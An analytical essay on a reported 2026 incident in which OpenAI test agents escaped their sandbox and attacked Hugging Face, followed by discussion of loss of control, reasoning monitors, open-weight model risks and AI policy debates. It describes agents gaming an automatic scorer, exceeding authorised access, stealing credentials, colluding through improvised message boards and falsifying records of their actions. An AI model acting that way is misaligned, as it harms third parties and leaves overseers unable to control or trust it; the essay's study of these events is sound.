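| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into another company. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

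The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials, saw some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they had tampered with the company's public models and datasets. The agents also got into four accounts on four other services, according to an update from OpenAI (2026). On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

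Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July. A Fortune (2026) reporter compared a printout of it to a "strange, stapled Sci-Fi novel". OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the investigation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

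OpenAI set the period the three investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The records were too long for the investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had.

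### Competing explanations

| Reading | What it explains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An early loss of control | Agents ignored limits they understood, and started again after OpenAI's first repairs | People did stop them, and some agents refused to take part |
| Badly built sandboxes (LeCun) | OpenAI missed warnings and ran the test without its usual monitoring | Agents broke their instructions and knew it |
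| Too much secrecy (Delangue) | Outsiders could not see the warning signs inside OpenAI | OpenAI's own staff saw some of them and did not stop the test |
| Defenders lack usable models | Closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack | Why the agents attacked |
| A publicity stunt | OpenAI's announcement stressed how capable its models were | Hugging Face had already announced the attack |

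The security expert Marcus Hutchins favoured the last reading. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI did not invent the attack to advertise its models, though his description of the statement may be fair. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* made the opposite complaint, that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

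### Were the agents following orders?

LeCun told Forlini in October that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. According to Constantin, LeCun also called such incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI laboratories lacked a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

His first claim is wrong if "asked" refers to the agents' instructions. According to METR, each agent was clearly instructed to use only the intended flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. The agents discussed this restriction at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. They also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task. In one record published by OpenAI, an agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then reasoned that it still needed a solution.

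LeCun's claim more accurately describes what training had rewarded. In one earlier training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI found that such behaviour had increased during training. The OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace told a security conference in August that "frontier models really like to cheat", according to SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026).

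This version of LeCun's explanation is partly reassuring. The agents cheated to pass a test, and nothing in the published evidence suggests that they had a secret long-term plan or any wish to harm people. If they learned to cheat from bad rewards, fixing the rewards may stop it. OpenAI says it now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which Belrose and Pope would expect to help.

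But the explanation also fits the warning Russell has given since his example of the coffee-fetching robot, that an AI can do great damage in pursuit of an ordinary objective, without hating anyone. Here the objective was trivial. Within hours of setting up the new message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers. They kept going because they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI first announced that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get test solutions, but METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the agents' methods, so the attack could not have improved their results.

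Some agents also stopped working on their own exercises and instead collected access and credentials that might be useful to what they called the "swarm". One hesitated because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, but went ahead after another agent ordered it to, posting "GO" and setting a six-minute deadline. OpenAI had trained its models to work together on shared tasks, and thinks this training led them to cooperate where nobody had intended them to.

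The agents' search for credentials and wider access fits the thesis of instrumental convergence. But not all of them tried to keep running. METR found that some agreed to end their own runs early so that others could learn about the scorer. This is compatible with the thesis, in which survival is a means to a goal, and some of these agents thought they had already spoiled their own chances. Still, the incident is poor evidence that today's models will resist being switched off.

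The attack also supports LeCun's 2023 view that models like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe", though companies still use them as agents and have not switched to the design he prefers.

### Preventable, but not prevented

LeCun has much better evidence that the incident was preventable. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That test favours the software, since OpenAI had studied the incident and improved its monitoring by then. But even without such software, staff had several chances to act, beginning in late May, and missed them.

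In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software used in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. If that reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, the number would have fallen to

700 / 100 = 7

METR found that the group reached milestones a single agent could not have reached, so seven agents would probably have achieved much less. But one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest, so even a low rate of misbehaviour may be too high when a company runs tens of thousands of agents.

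Early comments by security researchers also supported LeCun. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that some blamed human error and a badly configured test environment. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) quoted Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University as saying of some of the accounts on other services that "the front door was left open". Other researchers called the attack noisy and old-fashioned, and thought defenders should have stopped it.

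The full reports came out a month after these comments and describe an escape that was harder to prevent. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in another company's software. They also found unknown flaws at Hugging Face. A better-designed sandbox would have exposed less software to the agents, as OpenAI acknowledged in its later changes. Still, OpenAI was trying to keep new systems in a sandbox, roughly as LeCun had said developers would, and its models found holes its engineers had missed. Sandboxes have to improve as models get better at finding flaws.

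The scale of the damage supports another of LeCun's arguments, that developers can learn from early failures. Nobody died, and OpenAI made expensive changes. It paused a form of training for its latest models, kept its largest planned run on hold and began monitoring its tests much more closely. It also deactivated the research model and locked away the weights, which it could do because it had the only copies.

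### Was it a loss of control?

In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) described the incident as the kind of warning shot that AI safety advocates had long worried about. The agents clearly acted against human wishes. They were beyond correction only temporarily, and mainly because nobody at OpenAI realised what they were doing. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July without knowing whose they were. Once OpenAI traced its alert on 19 July to the test, it stopped the agents and began to remove their access.

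The first attempt to correct the agents failed. When OpenAI took the affected service offline in early July, it deleted the message board, but agents built a new one by another method a day after testing resumed. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were already using such boards. It found that the training had reinforced the habit of improvising ways to communicate, and repairing the service did not change the model.

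Some agents behaved as their developers would have wanted. One saw what was on the board, called it "clearly unethical" and refused to help. Others acted to stop the transfer of private data. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% quickly joined in.

The agents also tried to hide what they had done, but not very well. METR found false records of their actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the report that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and they discussed this openly in written reasoning that investigators could read. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so developers may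 not be able to rely on this openness in future.

This looks like a temporary and limited loss of control, as OpenAI's phrase "warning shot" implies. It is much stronger evidence that AI agents will break rules to reach a goal than that people could not stop them if they tried. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### What Delangue asked for

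Delangue responded by demanding "radical transparency". In a post that ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* dates to 25 July, he said he had asked OpenAI's executives to release complete records of what the agents did. He also wanted computing power worth $100 million for people building defences against such attacks. Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were also pressing OpenAI for details, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions while the company investigated.

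OpenAI published a detailed report and showed METR about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, but allowed METR to publish only thirty excerpts of the raw reasoning. Publishing the complete records would let many more researchers check METR's conclusions, which matters because an AI did so much of the analysis. But the complete records would also contain working methods of attack, so OpenAI would have had to remove parts of them even if it had no secrets to protect.

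Publishing records of an incident is different from publishing a model's weights, and a developer can do either without the other. In OpenAI's announcement, Delangue treated the two as one, arguing that safety would come from working "in the open" with AI available to every defender. Published records might have helped outsiders notice the agents' habits in May or June. Open weights would have let outsiders study the same research model and also use it.

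His case for giving defenders access has more direct support. After closed models refused to help, Hugging Face's staff ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They analysed the recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attack data left the company. Willison (2026) called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Nvidia used the episode to promote a new alliance for open security tools the same week companies were signing the industry letter on open weights.

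Hugging Face reported that a separate AI-assisted system detected the attack and that the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, helped with the investigation afterwards. In some accounts, the model had a larger role than this evidence supports. Perrigo, for example, wrote that Hugging Face had been able to detect the attack only by using it. Hugging Face also said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a suitable model ready before an attack. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for approved defenders. The argument for defensive open models does not explain why the agents attacked, so someone can accept it fully and still see the incident as a failure of control.

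### Evidence from other models

One incident at one company is a small sample, but later tests also found problems. In August 2026, OpenAI announced stricter alignment requirements. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The July agents had also failed to stay within theirs.

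The decision is evidence for both sides. OpenAI found the problem before release and gave up a launch because of it, as LeCun expects developers to do. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But the company had failed to train the behaviour it wanted into the first version, even though the July attack was recent. The decision also depended on tests that could detect the problem, and a model that hid its deception better might have passed them.

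In October, Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect future models. GLM-5.3 belongs to the same series as the model Hugging Face used. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, rather than plotting against them, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

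That finding is relevant to Samin's objection to Belrose and Pope that an AI might behave well in training so that it can serve a hidden goal later. GLM-5.3 shows that a model can at least connect its behaviour in training with what later models will be like, but the finding does not show that a model with bad goals would succeed in protecting them.

The best independent evidence that present risk is low also comes from METR. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good goals.

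METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

LeCun could cite this review to support his view that current AI is too limited to threaten humanity. It gives much less support to his other argument, that people will keep AI under control by designing it well, because METR relied mainly on what the models could not yet do. Its conclusion applies only to Anthropic's models as of July, and in November the company released Fable 5.2, which is considerably more capable.

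## Evidence on what releasing weights adds to the danger

If OpenAI had published the weights of the research model that attacked Hugging Face, it could not have cut off access to the model. The danger that publishing a model's weights adds is called its marginal risk. Many open-model advocates argue that this risk is small for most releases, because the information is already public, and that defenders gain as much from a new model as attackers. There was little evidence against these arguments in early 2024, but there is now much more, especially in cybersecurity.

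### Six steps for measuring marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to work out how much danger open models add. Several of them worked for organisations that publish such models, including Meta and EleutherAI. For each kind of misuse, they wanted researchers to:

1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources
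2. establish how much of this harm already happens without open models
3. describe the existing defences
4. look for evidence of what open models add, compared with the internet, older software or closed models
5. consider how easily people could improve the defences, including with AI
6. state their assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into giving away money or passwords, illustrates the steps. The threat is an unskilled criminal who uses a language model to write emails that seem personal. Suppose the criminal already sends 10,000 emails without an open model, filters block 95% of them, and 2% of the remaining 500 succeed, which makes 10 victims.

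Suppose that an open model's emails are twice as convincing, so the criminal gets 20 victims instead of the 10 expected without AI. A closed model can write convincing emails too, and its developer may not be able to tell a scam from an ordinary business letter. If the criminal would get 18 victims with a closed model, publishing the weights adds only two. Email companies might then improve their filters to block 97.5% of these emails, which would bring the total back to 10. All these figures are invented, and they assume that the criminal sends the same number of emails as before. If AI let the criminal send three times as many, there would be 30 victims even with the better filters.

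When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, they found six incomplete. The phishing study identified the threat clearly but gave no evidence that open models could help criminals get past existing filters. A study of biological weapons did not compare what people could learn from a model with what they could find online, or account for controls on buying materials. Four of the seven offered no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that these gaps did not make the studies wrong, but did make them insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger.

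They did find considerable marginal risk in one area, fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce, and the available defences were weak. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, assuming that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers.

The method has limits, some of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged. It does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out AI takeover, so their results don't apply to loss of control.

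### Help with biological weapons

Early trials supported the view that language models gave attackers little help beyond what the internet already provided. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), researchers at the think tank RAND had small teams plan an attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts rated the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but a trial of that size could easily miss a moderate effect.

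Laboratories' own assessments became more worrying in 2025. In a small trial Anthropic reported that May, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was capable enough to require stricter safeguards, so it added them before release. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

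Two larger trials published in 2026 had different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that represented the work of producing a virus. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences could have been due to chance.

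Together, the trials suggest that models from 2025 helped people much more with knowledge and planning than with manual work. The laboratory trial supports Kapoor and colleagues' suggestion that information might not be the main obstacle to an attack, as well as Howard's proposal to protect laboratory equipment. But the trial is already out of date as a guide to open models, because the best of them now score about as well overall as the best closed models of September 2026, more than a year after the trial. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the sensitive ones.

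None of these trials directly measured what publishing weights adds, since most compared a model with the internet. The right comparison may be with a closed model, whose safeguards can also fail. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, about nine in ten participants with access to models said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. That makes the marginal risk of an open model of the same ability smaller than the raw results suggest. But the developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards after such a finding.

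OpenAI made a more direct comparison before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI cited this result when it released the weights.

This is how marginal risk should work, but it has a weakness when developers repeat the exercise. Each release becomes part of the background against which they judge the next. If ten successive releases each increased the risk by 10%, every one of them might look acceptable, but together they would multiply the original risk by

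1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

### Open models that can hack

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find security flaws automatically. To illustrate the state of the art, they showed that ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 both spotted the same mistake in a short piece of code.

The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, now sets much harder tests. In one, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, at about half the cost, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

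GLM-5.3 is more capable than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that its developer, Z.ai, specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities, then delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model.

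The most direct evidence against the claim that defenders gain equally comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Software developers sometimes publish a security fix before they deliver it to users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. In these cases, the fix helped the attacker until users received it. Firefox's developers could reduce the danger by shortening that delay, which is the sort of response that step five is meant to identify.

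These tests only measure ability, so to complete step four, researchers would also have to find out how often attackers succeed with an open model when they would have failed with other tools. Even so, Kapoor and colleagues' judgement that the marginal risk was low looks much weaker, because it depended on defenders keeping better tools, and their tools are now only a few months ahead.

### How far open models are behind

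In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the overall gap between open and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open model's score. On 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind that finding. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between a closed model released in March (157) and one released in April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

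Other estimates of the gap vary. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a shorter gap in cybersecurity than overall, the reverse of the latest figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average overall gap of four months for early 2026, up from three in October 2025.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
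| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two open models in cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

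The true gap may be longer than most of these figures. Raschka points out that laboratories have stronger models they haven't released. Developers can also prepare their models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones.

### What a few months are worth

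With a gap of six to seven months, a hacking ability that a company withholds in September may be available to download by March or April. Something close to this happened after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that an open model with similarly strong abilities had arrived about five months later. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Epoch AI's cybersecurity scores put GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview but above all other open models.

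People who want restrictions can argue that the delay was valuable because defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers could download anything comparable. If governments had prevented or postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, defenders would have had more time to repair those flaws.

Astral Codex Ten summarises the position of open-model advocates as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". They can use the same dates to argue that restriction is futile, because a determined attacker had only to wait until the end of the summer. One country also can't do much alone, because the best open models are Chinese. If the United States had banned every American open model, the best one available to download in December would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro.

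Which argument is stronger depends on how long it takes to prepare a defence. If defenders can fix the important flaws in three months, a six-month gap protects them completely. If a defence against a new biological threat takes three years, the same gap only shortens exposure from 36 months to 30. For biology, a short delay is therefore a poor substitute for a lasting agreement not to publish dangerous models or for better protection of laboratories and materials.

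Such an agreement would have to include China. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that safety testing would need to be global to be effective. He thought China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it would benefit too. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that at least one Chinese developer takes the risk of releasing weights seriously, but delaying a release by two weeks is a much smaller step than deciding not to publish.

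### Models that never learned

People who have a model's weights can often remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. Some researchers have therefore tried to build models that lack dangerous knowledge from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, from EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere, filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models performed as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, far more than models protected by earlier methods could withstand.

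This is promising for open release because it does not rely on the user's cooperation, but it has clear limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it with a question, for example through a search tool. The experiment used small models, and a much more capable one might work out some of what the filter had removed. The method also suits specialised facts better than general skills. A developer could leave out papers on dangerous viruses, but a model can't learn to repair software without also learning how it fails. Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, because defenders want that ability too.

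### Benefits to defenders and researchers

Z.ai reported using GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai rated 1,097 of them medium to high in severity, and some were about 40 years old. This is a benefit, but defenders with restricted access to Mythos Preview found several times as many flaws, so mass discovery does not require open weights. The two totals do not allow a fair comparison of the models because the searches covered different software.

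The better argument for open weights is that they let more people search. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's view that advanced tools should be available to small security teams and developers of open-source software, not only to those a few companies select. Even Hugging Face, which is large compared with most of these groups, had to turn to an open model during its July investigation. But even DeepLearning.AI, the company Ng founded, acknowledged in its article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* that the model's release lent credibility to both sides of the debate over publishing such models.

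Safety research has long benefited from open weights. Kapoor and colleagues list a study in which researchers traced how GPT-2 identifies which person a sentence refers to. It was one of the first detailed explanations of a language model's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Other researchers used open models to develop ways of marking AI-written text and to discover attacks that also worked on closed models. AISI says some of its work on making models transparent requires access to weights.

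Much of this work used models that pose little danger, and many of the everyday benefits also come from such models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes speech software for the Māori language and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants without an internet connection. A rule that restricted only the most capable models would not affect either.

Some questions can only be studied in capable models. Apollo found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its behaviour in training will affect its successors, which GPT-2 could not have done. A closed developer can let outsiders investigate such behaviour, but METR could study the July agents only for the period that OpenAI chose. Researchers who download GLM-5.3 can examine it for as long as they like, and they can repeat one another's experiments on the same model years later, when a closed developer would probably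 have withdrawn its model.

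## How the framing affected law and politics

Lawmakers had to decide what to do about open weights before most of this evidence existed. They were drafting their first rules for powerful AI in 2023 and 2024, while well-known researchers and investors told them the danger was science fiction. That charge could have influenced which laws passed, whom politicians listened to, or how people worded their warnings. Its effect on laws is hardest to establish, because fear of China, lobbying money and faults in the bills could have produced the same results.

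### Washington and Brussels in late 2023

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to share their safety tests with the government. Ng thought worries about extinction had also led to the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of licensing AI work, according to TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*.

On 6 December, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave a written statement to a US Senate forum on AI and "doomsday scenarios". In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (Casado, 2023), he listed "AI Doomerism" as the first risk. He argued that people were predicting the end of humanity with little or no data, and that the resulting panic could lead to rules that helped large companies, hurt academic research and let China overtake the United States. He also wrote that the industry had "now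 solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions, which was false because researchers had explained only a few behaviours, mostly of small models such as GPT-2.

The senators heard from both sides, since Bengio and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in the same forum. Congress passed no general AI law afterward, but this is weak evidence of Casado's influence because Congress has rarely regulated technology companies.

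European negotiators agreed the main terms of the EU's AI Act later that week. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. It exempts developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such risk. Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 exceeded that threshold.

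France, Germany and Italy had pushed for weaker rules on such models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The Act justifies the exemption by citing the benefits of open models for research and economic growth, but its list of systemic risks includes loss of control. European lawmakers therefore accepted much of the economic case for open models but did not dismiss the danger as fiction.

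### What SB 1047 required

California came closest to passing a law that open-model advocates considered a serious threat. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to developers who spent more than $100 million training a model with over 10^26 operations, or more than $10 million adapting one. The bill would have required them to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. It aimed to prevent harms such as mass deaths from a weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. It also included protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing centre for researchers and start-ups.

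Wiener amended the bill several times, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) describes:

| Issue | Earlier versions | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |
| Lying about safety plans | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties |
| Lawsuits by the state | Possible before any harm | Only when harm had happened or was imminent |
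| Shutdown | Unclear whether it covered published copies | Only copies the developer controlled |
| Oversight | A new state division | A smaller board of experts |

Some of these changes followed opponents' mistaken claims that developers would have to guarantee their models' safety and could go to jail for honest mistakes. Anthropic requested the limit on lawsuits. These changes are the clearest effects that critics had on the bill's text, and none depended on calling the danger science fiction.

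The bill could still have discouraged open releases. Brookings noted that people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that publishing a dangerous model was careless. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the bill "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". The effect would have depended on how dangerous the models became, since a developer whose model could not contribute to a catastrophe would have had little to fear from a jury.

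### Who called its premises fiction

Ng's main objection was that the bill regulated a technology instead of its uses. In *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone* (Ng, 2024), he compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for bombs, he reasoned, they would stop making useful motors. He acknowledged that nobody knew how to prevent people from removing an open model's safeguards, and treated this as a reason not to hold its developer responsible. Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, objected that al-Qaeda would ignore rules on uses and adapt an open model for terrorism anyway.

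LeCun warned that start-ups and universities would lose the models they relied on. "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," he wrote (quoted in Lovely, 2024, *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). He also wrote that such regulation was based on "the illusion of 'existential risks' pushed by a handful of delusional think tanks" (quoted in The Stack, *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech*).

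Andreessen Horowitz argued differently in public and in its letter to Wiener. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview on the firm's website, its partner Anjney Midha called the safety concerns "largely science fiction and theoretical". He thought models were very unlikely to turn into Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films. In August the firm's chief legal officer sent Wiener a 14-page letter that did not mention science fiction. The letter called Wiener's wish to protect Californians laudable but objected that the bill was vague and would burden start-ups and unlawfully interfere with interstate trade.

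That last objection still required a judgement about the danger, because courts weigh the burden a state law places on trade against its local benefits. According to a16z (2024), SB 1047's benefits were "essentially nil", partly because existing law already bans biological weapons and large cyberattacks. But a law that punishes attackers afterwards does not make developers check whether their models would help an attacker.

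Midha also argued that the threshold would soon cover many small developers. The final bill made that unlikely, because it covered only models that exceeded both the computing limit and the $100 million cost limit. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $25 million in 2028, and the bill would no longer cover it. The threshold's more serious flaw was that dangerous models might come to cost too little to train for the bill to cover them.

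In an opinion article for Fortune, the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li (2024) criticized the bill without calling the danger fiction. She called the bill well-meaning but objected to making developers liable for what others did with their models. She also feared that nobody would build on an open model if its developer could shut it down. Wiener had already amended the shutdown provision, though Brookings found its wording ambiguous until the final version. Lovely pointed out that a16z had recently invested in Li's start-up.

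Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, took a position between Li's and Midha's. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she objected that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and cited Kapoor and colleagues, who had found the evidence incomplete but had also cautioned that this did not make the warnings wrong.

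In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, published a report on open models that President Biden's executive order on AI had requested. The agency looked at marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the most capable models and prepare to act if the danger grew. Open-model advocates got the policy they wanted, but new evidence could overturn the agency's reason for it.

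Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig answered the science-fiction charge in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They wrote that if the risks were really fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This is a good argument for liability, since a company would never have to pay for a catastrophe that could not happen, but a weaker one for audits and safety plans, which cost money whether or not the risks are real.

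### The governor's reasons

Both houses of California's legislature passed the bill easily, so the charge of science fiction had not persuaded most lawmakers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but in his veto message he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve (Newsom, 2024).

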